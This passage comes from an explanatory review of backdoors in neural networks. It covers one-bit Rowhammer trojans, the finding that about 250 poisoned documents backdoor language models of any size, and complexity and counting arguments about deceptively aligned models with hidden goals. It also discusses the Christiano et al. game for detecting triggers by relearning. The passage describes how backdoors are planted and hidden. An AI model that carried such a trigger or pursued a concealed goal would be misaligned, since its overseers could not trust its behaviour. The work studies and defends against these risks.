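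Other researchers counted changed bits. Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and a flaw in memory chips called Rowhammer can flip some of them while a network is in use. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), two early attacks of this kind planted a backdoor in a ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. One needed to flip 84 bits and the other 12.

Then Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted a backdoor by flipping a single bit. They tested four image datasets with a different network for each, including a vision transformer for ImageNet. On average, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.06%. In an example from the team's *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025), the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.43% to 86.40%, a difference of three images in 10,000, and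 the trigger worked on every test image.

Flipping one bit can change a weight slightly or greatly, depending on what the bit encodes. In that example, the flip raised a weight from about 0.107 to about 1.707, sixteen times its original value.

A follow-up paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025), found that flipping one bit is also enough to plant a backdoor in quantized networks, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time on average, and clean accuracy did not measurably change.

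It is less clear how well such attacks work outside the laboratory. *ROBBIN* criticizes earlier results because they often reflect one favorable outcome on one device. Real memory faults can also flip other bits by accident, and a single stray flip can ruin a network. These problems matter a lot to anyone running a server but less for complexity, where the question is whether a backdoored network exists one bit away from a clean one, however hard it is to produce by disturbing a memory chip.

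Changing one weight is also the simplest example of a rank-one change, which is a change to a weight matrix that can be written as one column of numbers multiplied by one row. People who fine-tune language models (train them further on new examples) often use only low-rank changes because these take far fewer numbers to specify. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-one change takes 8,192 numbers, and an unrestricted one takes 16.8 million. So a rank-one backdoor in a language model would take only about 0.05% as many numbers as each matrix of this size that it changed.

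The one-bit result doesn't show whether so small a change would be enough to backdoor a language model. The George Mason University team had so far studied only images, though they suspected that the method could also work for speech recognition (George Mason University, 2025). The best measurements for language models are of how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor.

### A few hundred documents

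An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, without editing the weights. Researchers have usually measured the size of such an attack by its poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned. If a backdoor requires a fixed share, an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training set grows, and large language models should be hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and twice that much text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after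 a trigger phrase. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

They measured the backdoor by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the backdoor as working if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by 50 or more. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor did not work.

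The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

This makes sense because the clean documents practically never contain the trigger, so they give the model almost no evidence about what should follow it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for any dilution of the poisoned documents.

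"Near-constant" is a fairly loose finding, however. The team tried only three counts, and the smallest number of poisoned documents that works lies somewhere between 100 and 250. That number could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 from the smallest model to the largest without changing which counts succeeded. The training curves make a large increase less likely, because the backdoor began to work after a similar number of poisoned documents at every model size, most clearly in the runs with 500. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with today's leading models, and these experiments don't show what happens beyond that size.

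The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how they are spread over training. The team continued training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But when they used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the trigger became reliable only after four batches, or about 4,000 examples. They guess that the model needs a certain number of update steps on poisoned data, so packing many examples into one step wastes most of them.

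After training on five such batches and then on clean data, Pythia did about as well on eight standard language benchmarks as the original model. Accuracy changed most on a test of logical reasoning, where it fell from 23.0% to 22.0%. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it rose from 68.8% to 69.1%.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the backdoor. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave a similar result.

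Such a backdoor may not last. In the Pythia experiments, the trigger worked almost every time right after poisoning, but further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The backdoors planted in pretraining also didn't survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. That test used fairly small models, though, and Souly and colleagues note that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, backdoors persisted more in larger ones.

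### The cost of an edit and the cost from nothing

These numbers measure how much an existing network has to change to gain a backdoor. The argument about hidden goals depends on a slightly different quantity, namely how much more complex a solution with the backdoor is than one without it, when training could have produced either.

A ResNet-18 has 11.7 million parameters, which take up about 374 million bits at 32 bits each. Identifying the one bit to flip to plant the backdoor takes a little over 28 bits. Anyone with the clean network and those 28 bits can rebuild the backdoored network exactly, so the backdoored network's description length is at most about 28 bits greater than the clean network's, plus a constant.

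But this compares the backdoored network with one particular clean network, including every accidental feature it picked up in training. In the one-bit experiments, the researchers fitted the trigger to a feature the network already computed, and the flipped bit only made one class depend much more heavily on that feature. The 28 bits therefore cover only the change in that dependence, not the information needed to describe the feature itself.

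For a preference for simple solutions, the relevant comparison would be between the simplest network that does the task and the simplest one that also has the backdoor. If the simplest clean network has no feature that matches the trigger, the backdoored one has to include it, and the size of the edit understates the difference. The spare neurons in the digit readers also suggest that the edit understates the difference, since a planted neuron can replace one only if the network had more than it needed. Tyukin and colleagues recommend pruning as a defense partly for this reason.

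In other cases, the backdoor reuses an ability that every good solution would have. A face recognition network has to tell people apart with or without a backdoor. An assistant model trained on text from the internet can already continue a harmful prompt with harmful text, and safety training teaches it to refuse. The poisoned examples given to Llama only had to teach it when to give harmful answers, since it could already write them. Because the clean and backdoored models both need abilities like these, the abilities don't add to the difference in complexity between them, and the size of the edit is a fair estimate of the extra complexity. The same reasoning would apply to a hidden goal that mostly reused a capable model's knowledge of the world.

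The gibberish experiments come closest to measuring how much it takes to build a backdoor from scratch. Their models started from random weights and learned the trigger along with everything else, so there was no finished network to edit. But gibberish is about the easiest payload, since the model needs no particular skill to produce it.

Most of the other evidence also involves simple payloads. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects 16 attacks on image classifiers for systematic testing. It sorts triggers by features such as whether a person can see them, whether they cover the whole image and whether they differ from image to image. Its only distinction about the target is whether the label on a poisoned training image matches what the image shows. In nearly all the image experiments described above, the payload is a single label, often one of ten.

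Payloads for language models can be more complex, but most so far have been simple. Souly and colleagues reviewed the payloads in two earlier studies and judged that all but two make the model's output collapse into something like gibberish or one repeated phrase. The two exceptions insert security flaws into code and change what the model states as fact. They chose the switch to German as a less trivial test, but it is still one fixed rule that applies to every prompt. They call their selection a narrow subset of possible backdoors and leave open whether more complicated behavior, such as an agent taking harmful actions only in certain situations, would need more poisoned examples.

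## How many bits does an exception add, and what does that do to the odds?

A backdoor is an exception to a rule, and a programmer can add an exception to any program without rewriting the rest of it. This limits how much longer the description can get. Let f be the function that the clean network computes, T a test for the trigger, and P the payload, a function that gives the output when the trigger is present. The backdoored function f* returns P(x) if the input x passes the test and f(x) if it doesn't. With K for description length,

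K(f*) ≤ K(f) + K(T) + K(P) + c

K(f) is the length of the shortest program for the whole clean task, which for a language model would be enormous. K(T) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the trigger. If the trigger is a secret phrase, most of that length is the phrase itself. K(P) is the length of the shortest program for the payload. The constant c covers the few instructions that test for the trigger and then choose whether to run f or P. It depends on the programming language but not on f, T or P, as long as each program marks its own end so that the computer can find where the next one starts.

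No general method computes K exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. For the backdoored digit reader, the exception might take 60 characters, or 480 bits, in an ordinary programming language. The payload is short because it can call f and add one to the answer. An exception only has to supply what the clean program lacks. Even the Dilithium2 signature check, which has about 13 million parameters, might fit in a program of about 100,000 bits.

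The inequality gives only an upper bound on the length of f*, which can be shorter than f. Suppose the training data are the calendar years from 1901 to 2099, and the task is to say which are leap years. The rule "divisible by four" (f*) is correct for all of them. The true rule (f) takes more bits because it has an extra clause for century years, and the two rules disagree about 2100. In this case, a preference for short programs favors the function that is wrong outside the training data.

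### Small compared with what?

The argument from backdoors relies on such additions being tiny next to the whole model. Carlsmith makes a similar estimate for goals, asking how many parameters a model could save by having a very simple goal instead of a complicated one such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes at most about a million parameters on average.

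That overstates the saving, because a model that only pretends to be honest needs the concept too. The two models can differ only in how many parameters it takes to turn a concept they already have into a goal. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), so a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a goal of average complexity takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one, a difference of one twenty-billionth of the model.

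Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favors simplicity. If it favors simpler algorithms because they free up parameters, as Carlsmith thinks, then the 50 bits should be measured as a share of the model's size, since 50 spare parameters in a trillion would barely lower the loss.

Many theoretical arguments use a different model, in which each function starts with a probability proportional to 2^−K(f). The odds of the backdoored function against the clean one are then

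P(f*) / P(f) = 2^−(K(f*) − K(f))

The odds depend only on the difference in length between f and f*, not on the size of the model. Ten extra bits make f* about a thousand times less likely than f, and fifty make it about 10^15 times less likely. A thousand extra bits make it 2^1000, or about 10^301, times less likely, whether f takes a million bits or ten trillion. Under this prior, a specific backdoor that adds a negligible fraction to a model's length is still extremely improbable unless the data favor it.

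Evan Hubinger, a coauthor of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, also counts in absolute bits. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), he argues that training favors deceptively aligned models and that the size of their advantage matters a great deal. Something as modest as combining several models might overcome a 10-bit advantage, but a 10,000-bit advantage may require developers to change training fundamentally. He doesn't claim to know which figure is closer to the truth.

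Some evidence suggests that training behaves roughly like this prior. Carlsmith describes experiments by Mingard and colleagues on small networks with random weights, in which functions whose outputs compress well turned up more often. Hubinger cites related work from the same group, which found that gradient descent produces a given function about as often as drawing random weights does when only the networks that fit the data are kept.

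The theory behind these experiments relies on the Levin bound, under which the probability of drawing a function f at random is at most 2^(−K(f) + a constant). Carlsmith suspects that this bound is nearly uninformative, since it seems to hold for any distribution over parameters. The bound also only caps the probability of each function, so it doesn't fix the ratio between two functions' probabilities, which the argument about backdoors needs.

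### Why more clean data doesn't help

In Bayesian updating, each example multiplies the odds between two functions by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. If f and f* give the same answers on clean data, every ratio is 1, so even a trillion clean examples leave the odds unchanged.

Clean data therefore don't change the odds of a backdoor, and only the prior separates the two functions. This holds as long as the trigger never appears by chance. A trigger that fires on one clean input in a million would fire about a thousand times in a billion examples, and each time the correct answer would be evidence against f*. A 128-bit secret pattern would essentially never appear by chance.

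The same is true of a hidden goal. Whether it starts a thousand bits behind the benign goal or ahead of it, more training data of the same kind won't change the gap.

### Adding up all the exceptions

The factor of 2^1000 applies to one particular function. But someone worried about hidden behavior doesn't care which backdoor a network has, and there are a great many possible ones. There are up to 2^c codes of length c bits, so if each exception of that length has a weight of 2^−c, their total weight could be close to 1.

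The Kraft inequality limits this sum. It applies to any code in which no code word is the beginning of another, which is the condition for programs that mark their own end. If the words have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, then

2^−ℓ₁ + 2^−ℓ₂ + … ≤ 1

To see why, suppose we flip a coin for each bit until the bits spell a code word. A word of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. Only one word can come up, so the probabilities add to at most 1. A code that uses all 2^100 words of length 100 has no room for words of any other length.

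Now add up the weight of every function that consists of f plus one exception, relative to the weight of f itself. The triggers contribute at most 1, by the Kraft inequality, and so do the payloads. What remains is the cost of joining the pieces:

total weight of exceptions / weight of f ≤ 2^−c

where c is again the constant from the first inequality. The length of the trigger has disappeared, and the answer rests on the constant that theorists usually ignore.

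Suppose an image classifier has ten labels, joining an exception to its program takes 20 bits, the trigger can be any 100-bit pattern, and the label takes 4 bits. A single backdoor then adds 124 bits, which puts its odds against the clean function at 1 in 2 × 10^37. But there are 10 × 2^100 possible backdoors, and their combined odds are about 1 in 1.7 million. With 1,000-bit patterns, the odds of any single backdoor fall to about 1 in 10^308, but the combined odds stay the same.

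The total depends on how many bits joining takes. At 5 bits instead of 20, the odds of some backdoor rise to 1 in 51, and at 40 bits they fall to 1 in 1.8 trillion. The odds of a harmful backdoor also depend on what share of the codes describe one. Many triggers would fire on clean data, which would rule them out, and many payloads would be harmless. If only one code in a million describes a harmful hidden goal, the odds fall by another 20 bits.

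This limit covers exceptions added to f. A rival that is shorter than f, like the simple leap-year rule, can outweigh it alone.

The same calculation applies to a network with 1,000 spare bits of weights, which clean data leave free, and a switch that decides whether those bits affect the output. With the switch off, all 2^1000 settings of the spare bits compute f. With it on, suppose that each setting computes f with a different exception. Counting functions gives one clean function and 2^1000 backdoored ones, which suggests that a backdoor is almost certain. Counting settings gives 2^1000 on each side, so the odds of a backdoor are the odds that the switch is on. A long argument about hidden goals also centers on whether to count functions or settings.

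### The dispute over counting

*Scheming AIs* sets out a version of the argument that Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument. A model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training without deceiving anyone, but a deceptively aligned model can do well with almost any long-term goal. Deceptive models therefore outnumber the others that do well in training, and other things being equal we should expect to get one. Carlsmith thinks some version of this reasoning underlies most of the case for expecting deception. He puts more trust in a looser form, on which a model could become deceptive in so many ways that the possibility deserves real weight, though he admits this form is not especially principled.

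Hubinger turns the count into a claim about description length. He assumes that every model that does well must understand the world equally well and plan equally well, so that only the goal differs. A model that has the designers' goal written into it must store that whole goal, which may be long. A deceptive model needs to store only the shortest possible long-term goal and can work out the rest as it goes. He compares only the shortest goal of each kind, on the grounds that the shortest one usually accounts for most of the total weight. The Kraft sum shows when this shortcut fails, as in the classifier example, where any single backdoor has far less weight than all of them together.

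Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the whole approach in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). They parody it with a counting argument that networks should overfit, meaning that they memorize their training examples and fail on new ones. Their test case is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all 992 examples. Almost none of these functions add correctly. By counting, the network should not have learned to add, but it did.

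Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for wrong answers on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test set. Many of them were close, in weight space, to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of the test set right.

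Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every outcome equal probability when nothing favors any of them. The results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope put the chance that deception emerges without anyone training for it at perhaps 0.1% or less.

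Several people who replied under the essay accepted its example but not the conclusion drawn from it. They argued for counting networks, or programs, instead of functions. Far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalize. Another commenter argued for hidden goals in the same terms, saying that a specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and that whatever bits follow will fill the blank with some arbitrary goal.

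Working out the weights in the addition example supports the first of these replies. An arbitrary table of answers to all 100 million problems takes about 1.4 billion bits. A random table has one chance in 19,999 of matching each training example, a loss of about 14.3 bits per example, so the tables that match all 992 examples have a combined weight of about 2^−14,200. A program that adds might take 1,000 bits, which would give it a weight of 2^−1,000, or 2^13,200 times the combined weight of those tables.

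Belrose and Pope offer a second parody, of the argument from simplicity. An overfitted network could give the same constant answer everywhere outside its training set, which is surely simpler than adding. The parody fails by the same calculation, because such a network would still need 14,200 bits just to store the 992 training answers.

These calculations don't carry over to backdoors, though. The memorizing functions are less likely because they need extra bits for every training example, so their odds get worse as examples accumulate. An adder with a backdoor computes its training answers with the rule for addition, as the clean adder does, and needs extra bits only for the exception, however many examples there are. Networks generalize well to clean test data, which is strong evidence against giving every function equal weight but little evidence about exceptions, since they don't change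 the clean test score.

Belrose and Pope have a fair complaint about how people present the argument. Hubinger's talk says that there is essentially one way to be a model with exactly the designers' goal. That sounds like a count of functions, since any such function has an enormous number of weight settings. One reader of the essay also asked what the counting adds once you weight everything by simplicity. Someone who sees a coin land heads 600 times in 1,000 can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong. In the Kraft sum, the number of exceptions can cancel the length of the trigger, but it can't cancel the bits needed to join the exception to the rest.

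Even if we agree to weight by simplicity, we still have to choose a measure. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which you draw a random chord of a circle and work out the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Each way of drawing the chord is uniform over something different, so the answer is 1/3 if you pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

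A commenter objected that friendly minds would make up only a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of minds. The post's author replied with an analogy from biology. Most DNA sequences that could produce an organism as clever as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution gives clever animals legs quite reliably. The author still gives counting arguments some weight as evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

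Other measures of complexity would penalize the same backdoor differently. Belrose and Pope argue that networks favor functions whose outputs change gradually with the input. If so, a trigger that abruptly switches behavior would face a penalty that has little to do with program length. In *Simple versus Short* (2024), Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, shows that even ideal Bayesian learning doesn't always choose by length alone. In his example, the learner infers a program from its outputs and allows for errors in reading the program's code. Of two equally long programs that fit equally well, it can prefer the one that still works when a symbol is misread. Murfet warns against equating neural networks' simplicity bias with any simple notion of description length.

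### Putting a price on a backdoor from poisoned documents

We can estimate how many bits a backdoor adds without choosing a prior by measuring how much evidence it takes to overcome whatever prior the training has. The poisoning experiments supply some numbers. Souly and colleagues did not make the calculation below, and it is valid only if training behaves like Bayesian updating.

Suppose that a backdoored model starts Δ bits behind the clean one. Each poisoned document is more probable under the backdoored model, by g bits on average. After n documents,

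odds of backdoored against clean = 2^(n·g − Δ)

The backdoored model becomes more likely than the clean one once n·g exceeds Δ. So Δ is at most n·g if the backdoor has taken hold after n documents, and more than n·g if it hasn't. In the gibberish experiments, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, so Δ lies between 100g and 250g.

The gain g is hard to estimate. A clean model assigns very low probability to the first few random tokens after the trigger, then adjusts its predictions to random text, so most of the gain probably comes from those first tokens. If the backdoored model saves 5 bits on each of the first ten, g is 50 bits. A far more generous guess of one bit saved on every token of a 1,680-token document makes g 1,680 bits.

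| Gain per document | Price is more than | Price is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 5,000 bits | 12,500 bits |
| 500 bits | 50,000 bits | 125,000 bits |
| 1,680 bits | 168,000 bits | 420,000 bits |

The highest figure, 420,000 bits, is only about one part in 500,000 of the largest model in the study, which takes up 208 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. But under a length-weighted prior, even the lowest figure, 5,000 bits, is a penalty so large that a backdoor will not appear without data that favor it.

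The experiments also suggest that the complexity of a backdoor doesn't grow in proportion to model size. The largest model had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed at most 2.5 times as many poisoned documents. If a backdoor took up a fixed share of the model, the number of documents should have grown about as much as the model did, unless each document had far more effect on a larger model. Bayesian updating also predicts Souly and colleagues' finding that extra clean text offered no protection.

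This figure is for one specific backdoor, and it includes the bits that identify the trigger phrase. The model has to learn from the poisoned documents which phrase matters, but a network that developed some hidden behavior by itself would not need any particular phrase. Having some exception or other could take far fewer bits. We can't work out how many from the number of poisoned documents, because the model learns the trigger, the payload and the link between them from each one at once.

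Two results from the same study don't fit the Bayesian assumption. The order of the examples shouldn't matter to a Bayesian learner, but Pythia needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in a few batches. Clean text also shouldn't change the odds between two models that predict it equally well, yet continued training on clean text slowly weakened Pythia's backdoor. Either the backdoored model was slightly worse at predicting clean text, or gradient descent erodes behavior that the training data no longer reinforces. If gradient descent does erode it, ordinary training gives some protection that a calculation in bits leaves out.

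## When can the original behavior be recovered by learning the function again?

A new network trained on a suspect model's answers to clean inputs should learn the ordinary behavior without the backdoor, because those answers contain almost no trace of it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) works out when this approach is guaranteed to succeed. Its theorems describe a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor and a defender has to recognize the trigger when it arrives.

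### The game

Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that detecting a backdoor by inspecting the model alone can be infeasible. Christiano and colleagues therefore also give the defender an input and ask only whether it is the trigger. The models are functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to a fixed class, such as the functions that a network of a given design can compute. The game has five steps.

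1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to differ from f at the trigger, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger.
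5. The defender accepts the input or rejects it as a trigger.

The defender sees the function's full description and can collect its outputs on as many random inputs as she likes. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. Guessing succeeds half the time, so a method is useful only if it succeeds more than half the time against every attacker.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before the trigger is drawn. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and call either one the original, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. The defender can also fail if the attacker only sees the trigger before choosing f. Take the class of functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knows the trigger x* can choose the f that answers 1 at x*, and an f* that answers 1 at a different random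 input. Whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with the trigger, she sees a function with one exception and an input unrelated to it. She can only guess, even though the class is very simple.

### When the defender wins

Whether learning the function again can recover the original behavior depends on the VC dimension of the function class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

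Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. More precisely, the best method wins with a probability of at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. Both formulas stop at one half, which is what guessing achieves. For a class with d = 1,000 they give these limits:

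| Share of inputs on which f* may differ (ε) | Best method wins at least | No method guarantees more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

The upper limit comes from an attacker who finds d inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The attacker assigns probability ε to each input except one, and the remaining probability to that one. If the trigger is one of the rare inputs, the attacker can flip the answer only there. Since every labeling of these inputs is possible, the flipped function looks no more unusual than the original.

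### Relearning and voting

To reach the lower limit, the defender relearns the function from a small random sample of its outputs, predicts the output at the input she received, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual output, she rejects the input. Christiano and colleagues adapted this method from work on poisoned training data. The method uses a learning algorithm from 1994 that, given m − 1 examples, mispredicts the output at the next random input with probability at most d/m.

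Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. In the proof, the defender uses about 1/(5ε) = 200,000 answers in each round. A round can fail in two ways.

- The sample may include an input on which f and f* differ. The chance of this is at most 200,000 × 0.000001, or 20%. In all other rounds, the sample is exactly what the original function would have produced.
- The learner may mispredict f at the trigger even when it has f's own answers to learn from. The chance of this is at most 1,000/200,001, or about 0.5%.

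The 0.5% figure applies at the trigger because the trigger was drawn at random from the same distribution as the samples. The learner has never seen a backdoored answer, so the trigger is like any other test input.

Over 2,000 rounds, samples containing a backdoored answer spoil at most 400 rounds on average, and the chance that they spoil 500 or more is below 1 in 20,000. The chance that the learner's own mistakes spoil 500 or more is at most 2%. If neither happens, fewer than 1,000 rounds are spoiled, so most of the votes are right and the defender catches the trigger. On a clean function, she raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time. Averaged over the backdoored and clean cases, she wins at least 98.5% of the time.

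More rounds would not remove the remaining 1.5%, because every round concerns the same input, and a learner that tends to get that input wrong will keep getting it wrong. A single larger sample could make things worse. The 2,000 rounds use 400 million answers in total, and up to about 400 of those may come from inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the original. A learner trained on all of them together might learn the backdoor too.

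ARC argues that ε should be small enough in practice for hidden goals, because a deceptive model that misbehaved on more than about one input in d would do so often during training, and training would correct it. We can check this roughly with the ratio that Souly and colleagues used, about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If d equals the number of parameters and each token counts as one input, the guarantee starts to beat guessing when ε falls below 1/(30d). A behavior that rare would come up less than once, on average, in training. So a behavior that training never touched is roughly rare enough for the guarantee to beat guessing, but not necessarily rare enough for the guarantee to be strong. ARC adds that VC bounds are weak for neural networks and that real learners often do better, which would help the defender.

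This bears on the argument from simplicity because learning the function again can protect well against an exception that adds few bits to a large model, provided the exception is placed at random. A fresh learner almost never reproduces such an exception, since the clean answers don't favor it over the other possible ones. The bit count in the last section gave the same result, but only for a learner that weights functions by their length. The voting theorem doesn't need that assumption.

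### Sampling functions near the given one

Christiano and colleagues also prove a version that replaces relearning with random sampling. Write f′ for the function the defender received, and |h − f′| for the share of inputs on which another function h disagrees with it. The defender starts with a prior P over the class and draws one function h with probability

Q(h) ∝ P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|)

This is a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use to describe the states of a system at a given temperature. Functions closer to f′ are more likely, and a larger m concentrates the distribution more tightly around f′. The defender rejects the input if h and f′ disagree on it.

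The method works because the distribution barely depends on whether the defender holds f or f*. The two differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so switching between them changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most exp(2mε). A function drawn near f* is therefore almost as likely to give f's answer at the trigger as one drawn near f. A larger m makes the drawn functions more accurate but also more likely to reproduce the backdoor.

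In the example with d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, m = 400,000 is a good compromise and makes the factor about 2.2. With a suitable prior, functions drawn near f disagree with it on at most about 1.7% of inputs, so the method fails at most about 3.9% of the time. This guarantee is somewhat worse than the one for voting, and in general it is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

Despite this, Christiano and colleagues think this approach has a better chance of catching real backdoors. It needs one draw instead of thousands of retrainings, and people could approximate that draw by adding random noise to the weights of the existing network, much as researchers do to estimate the learning coefficient. They also hope it could flag odd behavior in f itself that no attacker added.

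### Spare capacity

In the game, the trigger comes from the same distribution as the clean data, while Gu and colleagues' bright patch never appears in clean data. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines a different game in which the distribution stays fixed and the attacker may choose particular inputs. Each setup makes defense easier in one way and harder in another.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies triggers that never appear in clean data. An attacker adds mislabeled examples to the training data, each with the same change, or patch, applied to it. The attack depends on how much room the class of functions has left once it fits the clean data, which the paper calls the memorization capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the class can label in any way while still agreeing with the true labels on clean data with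 probability 1. It is never larger than the VC dimension.

Suppose a linear classifier takes 784-pixel images as input, and 100 of the pixels are dark in every clean image. The weights on these pixels don't affect any clean answer, so the memorization capacity is at least 100. An attacker could plant 100 backdoors at once, each with its own patch and chosen label. If clean data instead fill a solid region of the input space, and the classifier has a flat boundary through the origin, the capacity is zero, because any other such boundary would misclassify some clean inputs.

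Manoj and Blum prove that, in their setting, an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data if the capacity for the available patches is at least 1, and cannot if it is 0. The number of poisoned examples they prove is enough does not depend on the number of clean examples, which fits what Souly and colleagues found in language models. That number grows with the VC dimension, but it is only an upper limit on how many are needed, so it doesn't conflict with Souly and colleagues' results for larger models.

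The backdoored digit reader needed no extra parameters because a network larger than its task requires already has room for exceptions. Relearning from clean data doesn't guarantee the original behavior on these exceptions, because clean data don't determine their labels. The new network's behavior on them depends on its initialization and what its training favors.

Some preferences for simple functions can rule out a backdoor. Manoj and Blum consider one such preference, a linear classifier that must have a wide margin, meaning that every training example lies well away from the boundary between the two classes. If the patch moves inputs by no more than the margin, and the data contain enough clean and poisoned examples, then no classifier with that margin fits them all. The training error stays above zero, which reveals the poisoning. The theorem gives no such protection against a larger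 patch.

### When the defender has limited time

The voting proof relies on a 1994 algorithm that takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any efficient learner for the class can replace it, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. For richer classes, efficient defense can fail completely.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient defense can fail for the class of all circuits of logic gates whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. An attacker can choose f and f* that differ only at the trigger, so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. According to ARC, these circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, since ε is only 2^−n.

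The original function in this construction is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker can make a "punctured" key that computes the function on every input except the trigger. The correct output at the trigger still looks random to anyone holding the punctured key. The backdoored circuit contains this key and a wrong output for the trigger. Obfuscation hides that the circuit treats the trigger separately.

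The proof uses an intermediate circuit that contains the punctured key and stores the correct answer for the trigger. This circuit computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. An efficient defender can't notice if the stored answer is then replaced with the wrong one, because she can't tell which answer is correct. She also couldn't recover f by relearning it, even if nobody had tampered with it, because no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function.

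Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who can only poison training data can't hide a trigger rule in this way. If a training procedure picks up the rule from labeled examples, anyone with as many labeled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the size of the number in one secret position, 10,000 poisoned triggers were enough to plant the backdoor. The attackers' models then distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, the level of chance. The attackers' models had memorized much of their training data but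 had not learned the rule.

These defenders had an advantage that Christiano and colleagues don't allow, because they learned from sequences already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Triggers were also common, making up half of all possible sequences. Still, gradient descent could not find the harder rule even with thousands of examples, which is some reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce a cryptographically hidden trigger.

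### Detecting a trigger without learning

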